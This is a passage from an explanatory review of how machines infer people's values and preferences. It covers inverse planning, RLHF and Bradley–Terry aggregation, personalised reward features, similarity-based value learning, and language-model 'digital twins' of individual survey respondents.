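| Expected share of people who overlook the buildings | Probability that Alice prefers the bakery |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 66.1% |
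| 5% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 19.5% |

If only 1% of people overlook the buildings, a machine with an accurate prior will assign a probability of about 80% to Alice preferring the restaurant. That preference is the correct inference for about 80% of the people who make the same three trips, but Alice is one of the exceptions. Three more trips with the same pattern would raise the probability that she prefers the bakery from 19.5% to 78%. So a machine needs more data to infer what unusual people want, even when its prior is accurate.

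More data can't help if the prior leaves out the correct explanation. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes two people who order several dishes and eat from each other's plates. A standard model would infer that each wanted to try several dishes. It doesn't represent relationships, so it can't infer that people might share food because they are close. The researchers had to add relationships to the model.

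A prior also depends on which people it comes from. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a driver from North Dakota will have learned to watch for ice, while one from southern California may ignore it. A machine whose prior came from people who share Nora's view of fairness might treat Paul's decision to leave the lottery money alone as an oversight and "correct" something he values.

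### Using a person's own values as the prior

A prior can come from what the machine already knows about the person, rather than from other people. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. If the machine already knows that Ben hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably thought the can contained tuna. This works however unusual Ben's tastes are, because the prior is based on Ben himself.

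The method needs earlier evidence, though, and people never get to show most of what they value. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, for instance, but he has never had to run away from one. He accepts that statistics about other people can predict which music someone will like, but doubts they will work in highly personal situations or for events that have never happened before.

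He therefore proposes inferring some of a person's values from others. An outcome's value is the reward it brings in itself plus its effect on other things the person cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the outcome's own reward, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is how much better or worse she expects xᵢ to turn out if o happens than if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and she believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 8%. Being vaccinated is worth −8 − (−20) = 12 to her, even if it has no other benefit. If she believed the vaccine raised her risk to 30%, it would be worth −10. A machine could then predict that she would refuse it without inferring that she wanted to be ill.

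De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning would wrongly infer that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, but whether it would depends on how researchers describe her situation. The standard method already separates the immediate reward from what a person expects later, so it could assign the penalty to flu if the description included flu as an outcome. If the description included only the vaccination, the method would make the mistake he predicts.

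His method still relies on an assumption about other people. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He infers this from the value the cousin presumably puts on health, but he has no evidence about this cousin in particular. He is assuming that people share basic values, rather than that they make the same particular choices. That is probably a better assumption, since Sotala's account also implies that people share their basic rewards more than the concepts they build on them. It works less well for the lottery, because an equal chance could be a basic value for Paul and mean little to Nora.

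Another possible source of explanations is a language model, which has learned from the writing of many people. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) tested this with a woman who liked Thai and Indian food but acted on these tastes only once, when she chose Thai. A language model proposed 20 possible sets of preferences, two of them correct, and a program then used inverse planning to score how well each explained her choices. The program gave the two correct sets a combined probability of 0.371, while the language model on its own gave them 0.047, less than the 0.10 they would get if all 20 were equally likely. The program did better because it didn't count her other meals as evidence of what she liked best.

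Even after the machine finds the correct explanation, it must still decide what to do. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to smoke only because they falsely believe it is nearly harmless. Alice's case is easy, because the machine can tell her about the unlocked building and let her choose.

### Models that are nearly right

Even with a good prior, a machine's model of how someone plans will never be exactly right. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that a very small error in the model of behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function. They measure the difference between the inferred and true reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all ways of behaving in the same order.

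For example, someone who goes to the bakery 51% of the time seems to prefer it, but someone who goes there 49% of the time seems to prefer the restaurant. A tiny change in behaviour reverses the inferred preference, which is the largest error possible on this scale. But the scale ignores how strongly people care, and a person who splits her trips almost evenly hardly cares which place she goes to. Some of these errors would therefore do little harm.

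*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It considers people whose behaviour fits a reward function close to their true one, for example because they are slightly mistaken about the goal of a task. The learned reward function will then work in new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour would, apart from the usual error from limited data. If a person is simply more consistent than the machine assumes, the machine will overestimate the size of the rewards but still get their order right.

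The two results are compatible, because the second applies only to errors that leave behaviour close to what the true reward function would produce. Alice's error doesn't qualify, because when the gate is closed she behaves as if she had the opposite preference. The machine has misjudged which options she thinks she has, and Skalse and Abate cite earlier research showing that such mistakes can be catastrophic. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have tried to reduce these errors either by adding detail to their models by hand or by learning from data how people plan.

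Sometimes a poor fit shows that the model is wrong. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver who wanted to reach a goal safely but tended to ignore ice, and drove over two icy patches about equally often. They then fitted a standard model that assumed the driver saw everything but might like driving on ice. Even the best-fitting version mostly drove over only one patch, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and was much more erratic than the original driver.

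Banerjee and colleagues' own method assumes that the rewards are known and infers what the driver pays attention to. It recovered three attention habits for each of 215 simulated drivers, using ten real traffic scenes and about 12 minutes of driving per driver. That is encouragingly little data, but they haven't yet tested the method on real drivers. They also gave the program the list of possible habits in advance, much as Rane and colleagues supplied the two construals.

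The erratic driver suggests how a reward-only machine would interpret Alice's behavior if it watched her for longer. Over 30 trips with the same pattern, she would go to the bakery ten times, although the machine would have predicted only 1.5 such slips. If it could adjust its estimate of how erratic she was, it would probably infer that she preferred the restaurant but was rather fickle. To discover its mistake, it would have to check when the slips happened, because all ten would be on days when the gate was open.

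## Learning one person's preferences from features shared with others

The machine that watched Alice had many trips from one person. Companies that train chatbots usually have a huge number of comparisons between answers, but only a few from each person. They use these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people choose the better of two answers, a program learns a reward function from their choices, and further training steers the chatbot towards answers with a high reward. RLHF usually learns one reward function for everybody.

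Newer models learn a set of features from many people, then estimate how much each feature matters to one person. Ten comparisons from a simulated person are enough for useful predictions. With real people who supplied only a few comparisons each, the best methods in two 2026 papers correctly predicted only about one more choice in a hundred than a single model for everybody did. These models can also get a preference wrong when none of their features captures it, and they can't be used to tell whether one person's preference is stronger than another's.

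### One reward function for everybody

Most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone chooses answer A over answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the reward. This is the formula for Alice's choices with two options and σ set to 1. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when a program fits this model to choices by people who want different things, without knowing who made which choice, the learned rewards rank the answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by its average probability of beating another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward function that can give any answer any number.

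At the model's best fit to the data, each answer's expected number of wins matches its actual number, apart from a small correction for a penalty on large rewards. A higher reward means more expected wins, so answers with more wins end up with higher rewards.

Suppose a chatbot's raters compare three ways of dividing the six dollars from the lottery. Sixty per cent rank an equal split first, four dollars for the winner and two for the loser second, and all six for the winner third. The other 40 per cent rank the four-two split first, all six for the winner second, and the equal split third.

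| Winner–loser | Share preferring it to each alternative | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| 3–3 | 60% (over 4–2), 60% (over 6–0) | 0.6 |
| 4–2 | 40% (over 3–3), 100% (over 6–0) | 0.7 |
| 6–0 | 40% (over 3–3), 0% (over 4–2) | 0.2 |

The program would learn that 4–2 is best, although most raters prefer an equal split to it. If nobody had asked about 6–0, the program would have learned that the equal split is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. If the majority pretended to like 6–0 better than 4–2, the Borda count of 4–2 would fall to 0.4 and the equal split would win.

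The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading about the grant makes each of the richer 80% one unit worse off and each of the poorer 20% twenty units better off. Mentioning it produces an average gain of 3.2 units, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving it out.

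If the poorer students gained only two units, the average would be a loss of 0.4, but every comparison would stay the same. No method that uses only these comparisons could distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this, but they also show that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by average benefit when people's differences affect every answer in the same way.

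### Shared features and personal weights

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, add one piece of information to the data, an anonymous label showing which comparisons came from the same person. The reward that person h gets from answer y is then

r(h, y) = w₁φ₁(y) + w₂φ₂(y) + …

where φ₁(y) is how much of the first feature the answer has, and w₁ is how much that feature counts for this person. Everyone shares the features, and only the weights are personal. The weighted similarity judgments about seals and whales had the same structure, except that here a weight can be negative.

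Suppose the features are brevity and humour. Answer A scores 3 for brevity and 1 for humour, while answer B scores 1 and 2, so the differences are 2 and −1. If Nora's weights are 0.5 and 2, her weighted difference is 0.5 × 2 − 2 × 1 = −1, and she has a 27% chance of choosing A. If Paul's weights are 1.5 and 0.5, his weighted difference is 2.5, and he has a 92% chance of choosing A.

Training starts from a language model that outputs several numbers for each answer instead of one. Training then adjusts these features and each person's weights together to make the choices people made as likely as possible. This doesn't require anyone to name the features or explain their choices.

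The learned features therefore needn't match anyone's concepts. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) proposed much the same model in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and they note that the division into features and weights isn't unique. For example, the program could replace brevity and humour with their sum and difference. Nora's weights would become 1.25 and −0.75, and every prediction would stay the same. Even a perfect fit would show that a few shared numbers can summarise people's preferences, but not that people think in terms of brevity and humour.

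### Why a new person needs few comparisons

When Paul is new to the system, the program keeps the features fixed and estimates only his weights. The language model that Barreto and colleagues used has about two billion parameters, but a new person adds only 32 weights in their main comparison. Estimating these is ordinary logistic regression, so a search can't get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Shenfeld and colleagues say that training a separate reward function for one person typically takes thousands of comparisons.

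With two features, Paul's weights define a direction on a flat map, and that direction determines which of any two answers he prefers. If he always answers consistently, a well-chosen comparison can halve the range of possible directions, so ten comparisons would narrow 360 degrees to about a third of a degree. Real people are less consistent, and more features require more comparisons, but the number of comparisons doesn't depend on the size of the language model.

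After the person answers each question, Shenfeld and colleagues' program finds the direction in which its estimate of the person's weights is least certain. For the next question, it generates two responses that differ in that direction.

Learning the features in the first place takes far more data, and it matters who supplies it. Barreto and colleagues give a limit on how far a model's measured error can be from its true error across the population. With m people and n comparisons from each, the main part of this limit grows with the square root of

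(W / n + B) / m

where W is how much the error varies within one person's comparisons and B is how much the average error varies between people. More comparisons per person reduce only the first term. Suppose W is 0.2 and B is 0.05. With 1,000 comparisons in all, this part of the limit is about 4.6 times smaller if they come from 1,000 people than if they come from ten.

Learning shared features requires more than one answer from at least some people, even though the formula favours asking each person only once. If a thousand people each answered once, we couldn't tell from the data that those who like short answers also tend to dislike jokes.

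### When the model lacks a feature

Suppose Paul dislikes flattery and doesn't care about length. He chooses the less flattering answer 90% of the time. The model has features for brevity and humour but none for flattery. In every comparison he sees, the two answers are equally funny, but one is short and plain and the other is long and flattering.

Paul chooses the short answer 90% of the time, so the program gives brevity a weight of 2.2 per unit of difference. Its predictions are excellent as long as the short answers are also the plain ones. Then someone trains the chatbot to give short, flattering answers. Paul has a 10% chance of choosing a short flattering answer over a long plain one, but the program predicts 90%, which is less accurate than a guess of 50%. A thousand more comparisons in which the short answer was also the plain one would have reduced the uncertainty in the estimated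 weight without correcting this error.

The shorter answer doesn't have to be the plainer one every time. If it is plainer in 80% of comparisons and Paul picks the plainer answer 90% of the time, he picks the shorter one 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The program then infers a weaker preference for brevity and treats the rest as noise, much as a reward-only machine would infer that Alice was fickle.

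With the same data, the outcome would be quite different if the model had a feature for flattery. Programs usually penalise large weights, so this one would give the two features weights of equal size, 1.1 for brevity and −1.1 for flattery. For the short flattering answer and the long plain one, these weights would cancel out and the program would predict 50%. Asking Paul about such a pair would then be useful. The method that Shenfeld and colleagues use looks for this kind of uncertainty, but it can't detect uncertainty about a feature the model lacks.

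Robotics researchers have studied both problems. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) says that the choice of features dramatically affects which reward functions a robot can learn. It considers a robot that acts on an incomplete set of features until a person corrects it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot uses patterns in the teaching data to detect features whose role the data leave unclear, then directs the person's attention to them. This method would help with flattery only if flattery were already on the robot's list of candidate features.

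Ignoring who made each choice can keep a model from learning a feature. If half of all raters like flattery and half dislike it, their choices cancel out in the pooled data, so training does little to make the model represent flattery. Barreto and colleagues found something similar. When they fitted personal weights to features from an ordinary reward model, the predictions were no better than those of a single model for everyone.

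### Simulated people

For their main tests, Barreto and colleagues simulated people comparing answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training examples. They defined 13 properties of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs. Each simulated person liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 possible combinations of preferences. The program wasn't told what the properties were and had to learn its own features.

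With ten comparisons from each of 500 new people, the program predicted about 70% of their other choices. Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons. Those comparisons give a language model much less information than a long interview would. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 people, so they can't identify one of 8,192. Evidently the program can make useful predictions without knowing all of a person's tastes.

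These simulated people added up weighted properties, as the model assumes, so the test shows that the method can find such a structure, but not that real people have one. Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models in place of people, with 50 comparisons from each new one. Their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But each reward model reflects the average opinion of a group, so this wasn't a test on individuals either.

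### Real people

The largest tests on real people use PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people in 75 countries and 21 language models. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learned features from 643 people and used about four examples from each of another 643 to predict their choices. Everyone in both groups had at least six conversations in the dataset. The predictions were right 71% of the time, compared with 61% for a single model shared by everyone.

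Two later papers compared the same method with their own. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for starting weights that a program can quickly adjust to a new person, and focuses more on people whose choices are hard to predict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) estimates a range of plausible preferences for each person instead of a single set of weights. The table shows accuracy for new people in PRISM.

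| Paper | One shared model | LoRe | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 61.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Cai and colleagues | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Lee and colleagues | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

Lee and colleagues used a different language model from the other two papers, so comparisons are safest within a row. The table shows the version of Cai and colleagues' method built on the same reward model as the other figures in that row. A version built on a newer reward model reached 65.2%. LoRe's ten-point advantage became a small disadvantage in both later papers, which makes the original result doubtful. The newer methods beat the shared model by only 0.7 and 1.4 points.

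More data from each person seems to help a little. All three papers also used comparisons that 40 paid workers made between summaries. Half of these workers were new to the program, and in the first two papers each new worker supplied 50 comparisons. When the other workers had supplied 150 comparisons each, LoRe beat the shared model in all three papers, by 2.4, 0.6 and 0.6 points. These averages depend a lot on who the new workers were, though, because there were only 20 of them.

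Shenfeld and colleagues report a more encouraging result from a different kind of test. Using about ten answers from each real user, their system wrote responses that beat GPT-4o's default responses in 67% of comparisons. But it might have won by finding a style that most people prefer rather than by learning each user's preferences.

The gains in PRISM may be small because people want much the same things from a chatbot, because four examples are too few, or because people care about properties that the features miss. People's choices may also be so inconsistent that no model could do much better. Researchers could test this last explanation by asking people to judge the same answers twice, as Marti and colleagues did with judgments about animals.

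A model with good average accuracy can also fail for some people. In one version of the method by Cai and colleagues, accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of new people was 37.9%, well below chance. This could be due to the missing-feature problem or to random variation in the test results. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 37%.

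When someone has supplied very little data, the program has to rely on what other people want. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which applies the idea to generated images, does this by splitting each person's weights into two parts:

personal weights = population weights + personal deviation

A penalty keeps the deviation small unless the person's choices support a larger one. As with Alice, this helps with most people but delays learning about anyone unusual. Suppose the population's weight on brevity is 1 and Paul's is −1. If his comparisons so far justify moving only halfway from 1 to −1, the program will estimate his weight as 0, as if he didn't care about length.

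A program can at least estimate how likely its predictions are to be right. Lee and colleagues compared each model's confidence with how often it was right. In PRISM, the average gap was 8.4 percentage points for the shared model and 2.7 for theirs. A chatbot with realistic confidence could ask Paul another question when its confidence was low, although it could still be confidently wrong about flattery.

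### Learning from human similarity judgments

A program could also start from people's judgments of how similar things are, rather than from features it finds in their choices. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a robot whose owner penalizes it for stealing candy. The robot should conclude that other kinds of theft are bad too, without trying them. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar.

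Their theory describes a learner that predicts the value of a new action from the values of similar ones. In the simplest case, it knows the values y₁ and y₂ of two actions and predicts

c × (y₁ + y₂) / (v + k)

for a new one. Here c is the similarity between the new action and each known one, k is the similarity between the two known actions, and v is an action's similarity to itself.

Suppose the robot has learned that two petty thefts are 30 and 15 points worse than neutral. If v is 1, k is 0.5 and a person's value for c is 0.6, the prediction for a third theft is 0.6 × (−45) / 1.5 = −18. A robot that used 0.3 for c would predict −9, half as bad. If it instead made an equally large mistake about k, using 0.2 rather than 0.5, it would predict −22.5, an error half as large. The theory therefore predicts that learning gets worse as the robot's similarities differ more from a person's, and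 that mistakes about how new actions relate to familiar ones hurt learning most.

Wynn and colleagues first tested this in simulations with 50 actions, each with a moral score. They gave the learner a correct table of similarities between the actions, then replaced a growing share of the scores behind it with random ones. As the table became less accurate, the learner earned less reward and chose more immoral actions. Beyond some point, the learner did worse than a standard method that ignored similarity.

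They then wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was from 0 to 100 and judged how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers also got a table of similarities from each of 20 language models. For each table, a simple learner used the similarities while it tried out 25 of the actions. It made 1,000 choices, each from ten options, and received roughly the human rating of the chosen action as its reward. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback.

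Learners whose tables were closer to the human one chose better actions in both stages and made fewer immoral choices while learning. As the theory predicted, similarities between the familiar and the new actions mattered most. The simulations changed only the table, which makes it more likely that the table itself was responsible for these results, although language models with more human-like tables may also be better in other ways.

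Wynn and colleagues repeated the experiment with ratings of ten qualities, including fairness and honesty, and found broadly the same pattern. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which a more human-like table made no significant difference to choices among new actions. The researchers suspect this is because difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities.

This exception matters because, although Wynn and colleagues describe the task as personalisation, their learner's target for each of the ten qualities was the average of 20 people's ratings. A table of similarities that fits most people may predict average ratings of fairness well but Paul's poorly. If he groups the lottery with card games, a learner that groups it with unequal sweets will wrongly apply what it learned about the sweets to the lottery. Wynn and colleagues suggest testing whether one person's similarity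 judgements would help a machine learn that person's values. Pooled features failed in the study by Barreto and colleagues, which suggests that individual judgements might help.

### Comparing the strength of two people's preferences

A chatbot that serves only Paul needs data on what he prefers, but one that has to give Nora and Paul the same answer also needs a way to compare how strong their preferences are. Shared features put the length of an answer on a common scale for both people, but not how much that length matters to each of them.

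Suppose answer A has one more unit of brevity than answer B, and B has one more unit of humour than A. Nora's weights for brevity and humour are 5 and 2, so she prefers A by 3. Paul's are 1 and 3, so he prefers B by 2. Their combined total favours A. But LoRe makes each person's weights add up to one. If the chatbot rescaled Nora's and Paul's weights this way, Nora would prefer A by 0.43 and Paul would prefer B by 0.5, so the total would favour B. Rescaling doesn't change which answer each person prefers, but it reverses the combined decision.

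The original weights don't reliably show who cares more, either. In the Bradley–Terry model, a difference of 3 means that Nora would choose A 95% of the time, and a difference of 2 means that Paul would choose B 88% of the time. Nora may care more, or she may care less and be more consistent. Someone who felt everything twice as strongly but was also twice as erratic would make the same choices.

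The economist John Harsanyi proposed a way to compare people anyway. His similarity postulate says that once we allow for differences in taste, upbringing and so on, we may assume that other people's basic psychological reactions are much like our own. To judge how much the lottery matters to Paul, Nora would imagine having his tastes and his history with card games, then ask herself how much she would mind if someone overturned the draw. A machine could similarly assume that people with the same tastes and history feel equally strongly.

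The obvious objection is that no choice could show the assumption to be false. The economist Lionel Robbins had argued in the 1930s that there is no way to test whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's. Harsanyi accepted that his assumption couldn't be tested directly, but thought people couldn't do without it. The evolutionary argument for a common human design gives it some support, but also allows for inherited differences of degree, such as in how strongly people feel.

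Asking Nora and Paul how much they would pay for their preferred answer wouldn't show who cares more either. Paul might offer two dollars and Nora one because he cares more about the answer, or because he cares less about a dollar.

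## Predicting one person's answers with a language model

Four comparisons between chatbot answers reveal little about Paul, but a two-hour interview might reveal much more. A machine could give the transcript to a language model, which has learned from many people's writing how their views and circumstances are related. The model serves as the common representation, and the machine uses the transcript to find Paul's place in it. If people share enough structure, the model should predict Paul's answers to questions he hasn't been asked.

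Language models can predict one person's answers to some extent, but less well than the accuracy figures suggest. In several tests, a model given hundreds of facts about a person did worse than simply predicting the most common answer for everybody. The most encouraging results come from interviews with about 1,000 Americans, but the interviews didn't improve predictions of what people do with money.

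### Two hundred statements about values

For *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called IndieValueCatalog from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about family, religion, politics and other subjects. They turned 253 of the survey's questions into statements. For example, one question asks people to rate their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10. In the coarse version of the dataset, a rating of 1 to 5 becomes a statement that the person is dissatisfied, and 6 to 10 becomes a statement that they are satisfied. The fine version has four statements for this question, from very dissatisfied to very satisfied. The dataset covers about 93,000 people, with an average of 242 statements each.

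The researchers showed a model between 50 and 200 of one person's statements, then asked it to pick that person's statements for 39 other questions. They did this for 800 people and three sets of held-out questions. On the coarse statements, the models they tested were right about 55% to 65% of the time. The table compares GPT-4o with other methods.

| Method | Coarse statements | Fine statements |
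|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, knowing only demographics | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, knowing 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Copying the most similar people | 73.7% | 59.5% |
| Small Llama model trained on the survey | 74.7% | 60.6% |

GPT-4o scored 60.6% on the coarse version when given 50 of a person's statements, and about the same when given only their age, income and other demographics. Adding demographics to the statements made no significant difference. On the fine version, GPT-4o did better with demographics alone than with 200 statements.

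Accuracy also varied between groups of people. Jiang and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the groups in each of 13 demographic categories, such as income, and averaged the results. A Llama model and a version of GPT-4o were both right 63.7% of the time, but their averages were 1.94 and 2.87 points respectively. Before training on the survey, the small Llama model was most accurate for people from Oceania and least accurate for South Americans. All the Oceanian answers came from New Zealand, and they clustered around fewer options than answers from other continents did. That makes them easier to guess, so the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect more knowledge of Oceania.

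### How the most common answer can win

GPT-4o, given 200 statements about a person, did slightly worse than a method that used no information about the person. An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 100 people who face the lottery choice, 80, including Nora, would split the money, and 20, including Paul, would leave it with the winner. A program that predicts everybody will split it is right about 80 people. Another program uses information about each person and predicts that 35 will leave the money with the winner. It is right about 15 of those 35 and about 60 of the other 65, so it is right about 75 people in total. If the researchers asked again later, 90% of people would give the same answer.

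| | Same prediction for everyone | Personal predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among the 80 who split | 80 | 60 |
| Correct among the 20 who don't | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Accuracy divided by people's own consistency | 89% | 83% |
| Correlation with real answers across people | none | 0.42 |

The first program has the higher accuracy, but it's wrong about Paul and everyone like him. The second has learned something about individuals, because a person it predicts will leave the money has a 43% chance of doing so, compared with 8% for anyone else. Only the correlation shows this, because it measures whether the predictions vary from person to person as the answers do.

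The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4o, because the most common answer comes from thousands of people who answered the same question, and GPT-4o hadn't seen their answers. The method that copies similar people also used those answers. It finds the respondents who share the most statements with a person, then predicts whatever most of them said. It did almost nine points better than the most common answer, so a person's other answers help a lot in predicting the missing one, and GPT-4o used little of that information.

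In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked four models to predict a person's answers from demographics alone. They compared the models with a lookup table, which returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. On American attitudes, the best model tied with the table at 59% accuracy. On 16 value questions from the World Values Survey, the table was right 39% of the time, while the models were right 17% to 25% of the time when they had to give a single answer.

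The models also exaggerated how much a person's group determines their opinions. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% among simulated ones. A machine that relied on such a model would predict Paul's opinion of banks from his vote with far too much confidence.

### Two hours of conversation

An interview can reveal things about a person that their demographics don't. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on current issues, and asked follow-up questions based on their answers. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to answer as that person would.

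The test questions came mainly from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Nobody answers such a survey in exactly the same way twice, so participants took it again two weeks later. Park and colleagues scaled the model's accuracy for each person by that person's own consistency:

scaled accuracy = share of answers predicted correctly / share of answers the person repeated

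On average, the model predicted 68.85% of answers and people repeated 81.25% of them, which gives 0.85. With only basic demographics, it scored 0.71.

A 2026 revision of the paper repeats the test with Claude Opus 5.5, leaving out 27 questions that were too similar to ones in the interview. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between predicting the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency each method closes.

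| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy | Scaled accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | about 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.77 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

Scaling makes every method look better, since even always guessing the most common answer scores about 0.75. But the interviews still close half the gap. When Opus had an interview and survey answers, its predictions matched the real person's answers 73% of the time and its own generic predictions, made for no particular person, 64%. With demographics alone, its predictions matched the generic ones more often (75%) than the person's answers (61%).

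On the same questions, Opus, the newer model, beat GPT-4o by 3.9 points when both had the interview and by 4.2 points when both had only demographics. Most of the improvement may therefore come from better predictions of how Americans in general answer, rather than from better use of the interviews.

The interviews also failed to improve predictions for five games played for real money. One was the dictator game, in which a person decides how much of a sum to give to somebody else. That decision is closer to the lottery than any survey question is. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error across the games was 0.28 with an interview, 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 for a program that predicted the average choice. People's own choices changed by 0.21 in two weeks, so there was room to do better. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the simulated players' tendency to choose whatever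 earned them the most. They also suggest that an interview may capture the values a person expresses without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

### Telling people apart

A digital twin is a model of one real person, meant to answer new questions as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared the twins' answers with theirs on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. They measured accuracy on a scale from 0, the largest possible error, to 1, an exact match.

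| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Giving the model 500 of a person's answers barely changed its accuracy. The correlation rose to 0.20, but that means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation between people. The correlation was above zero even when the model had no information about the person, because some people saw different versions of a question. The twins' answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

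Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve without accuracy improving. If two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, predicting 3 for both is off by one for each person. Predicting 3 and 5 is equally far off but puts them in the right order.

Correlations from different studies aren't always comparable. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 for personality, but they calculated it by comparing each person's predicted and actual scores across five traits. If most people are more agreeable than neurotic, a model can do well on this measure by predicting the same typical profile for everyone. Given only demographics, Opus reached 0.73, although its average error was no smaller than it would have been from predicting the average score on each trait for everyone.

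*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) used up to 766 answers from each of 500 people in a long-running German survey. It compared people with each other and reached a correlation of 0.59. One model's accuracy rose from about 65% with no personal information to 76% with all of it. But only seven of the 183 test questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Many of the others were about work, housing or migration, where one fact about someone's life often implies another.

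People with unusual traits are again the hardest to predict. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues had four older models fill in a personality questionnaire based on a person's Facebook posts. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions, and neither did adding more of them. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often gave answers near the middle of the scale. Such errors have little effect on the average, because few people have extreme scores.

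### Differences specific to one question

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured exactly what digital twins miss. They divided each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer + personal tendency + question-specific difference + noise

Suppose people rate how fair it is to leave the lottery money with the winner, from 0 to 100, and the average is 30. Paul says 80, which is 50 points higher. If he answered many times, he would average 75, so 5 points of that gap are noise. Another 5 come from his tendency to rate everything 5 points higher than other people do. The remaining 40 are his particular view of this question, and they matter most for teaching a machine his values.

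Ahn and colleagues analyzed data from about 2,000 people who answered the same questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. They estimated that 38.8% of the variation around the average answers was noise, 6.4% was personal tendency and 54.8% was specific to the question. The language-model twins recovered about a third of the personal tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of the question-specific part, so asking people directly could have taught a machine much of what the twins missed.

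In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer beat the language model by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. This explains why two studies of the same digital twins seemed to disagree. In the earlier study, Toubia and colleagues used scaled accuracy and found that the twins did well. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed that test, the twins scored 89.0% of people's own consistency, while the average answer scored 92.6%. Peng and colleagues used correlations across people, which predicting the average answer can't raise, and found that the twins did badly.

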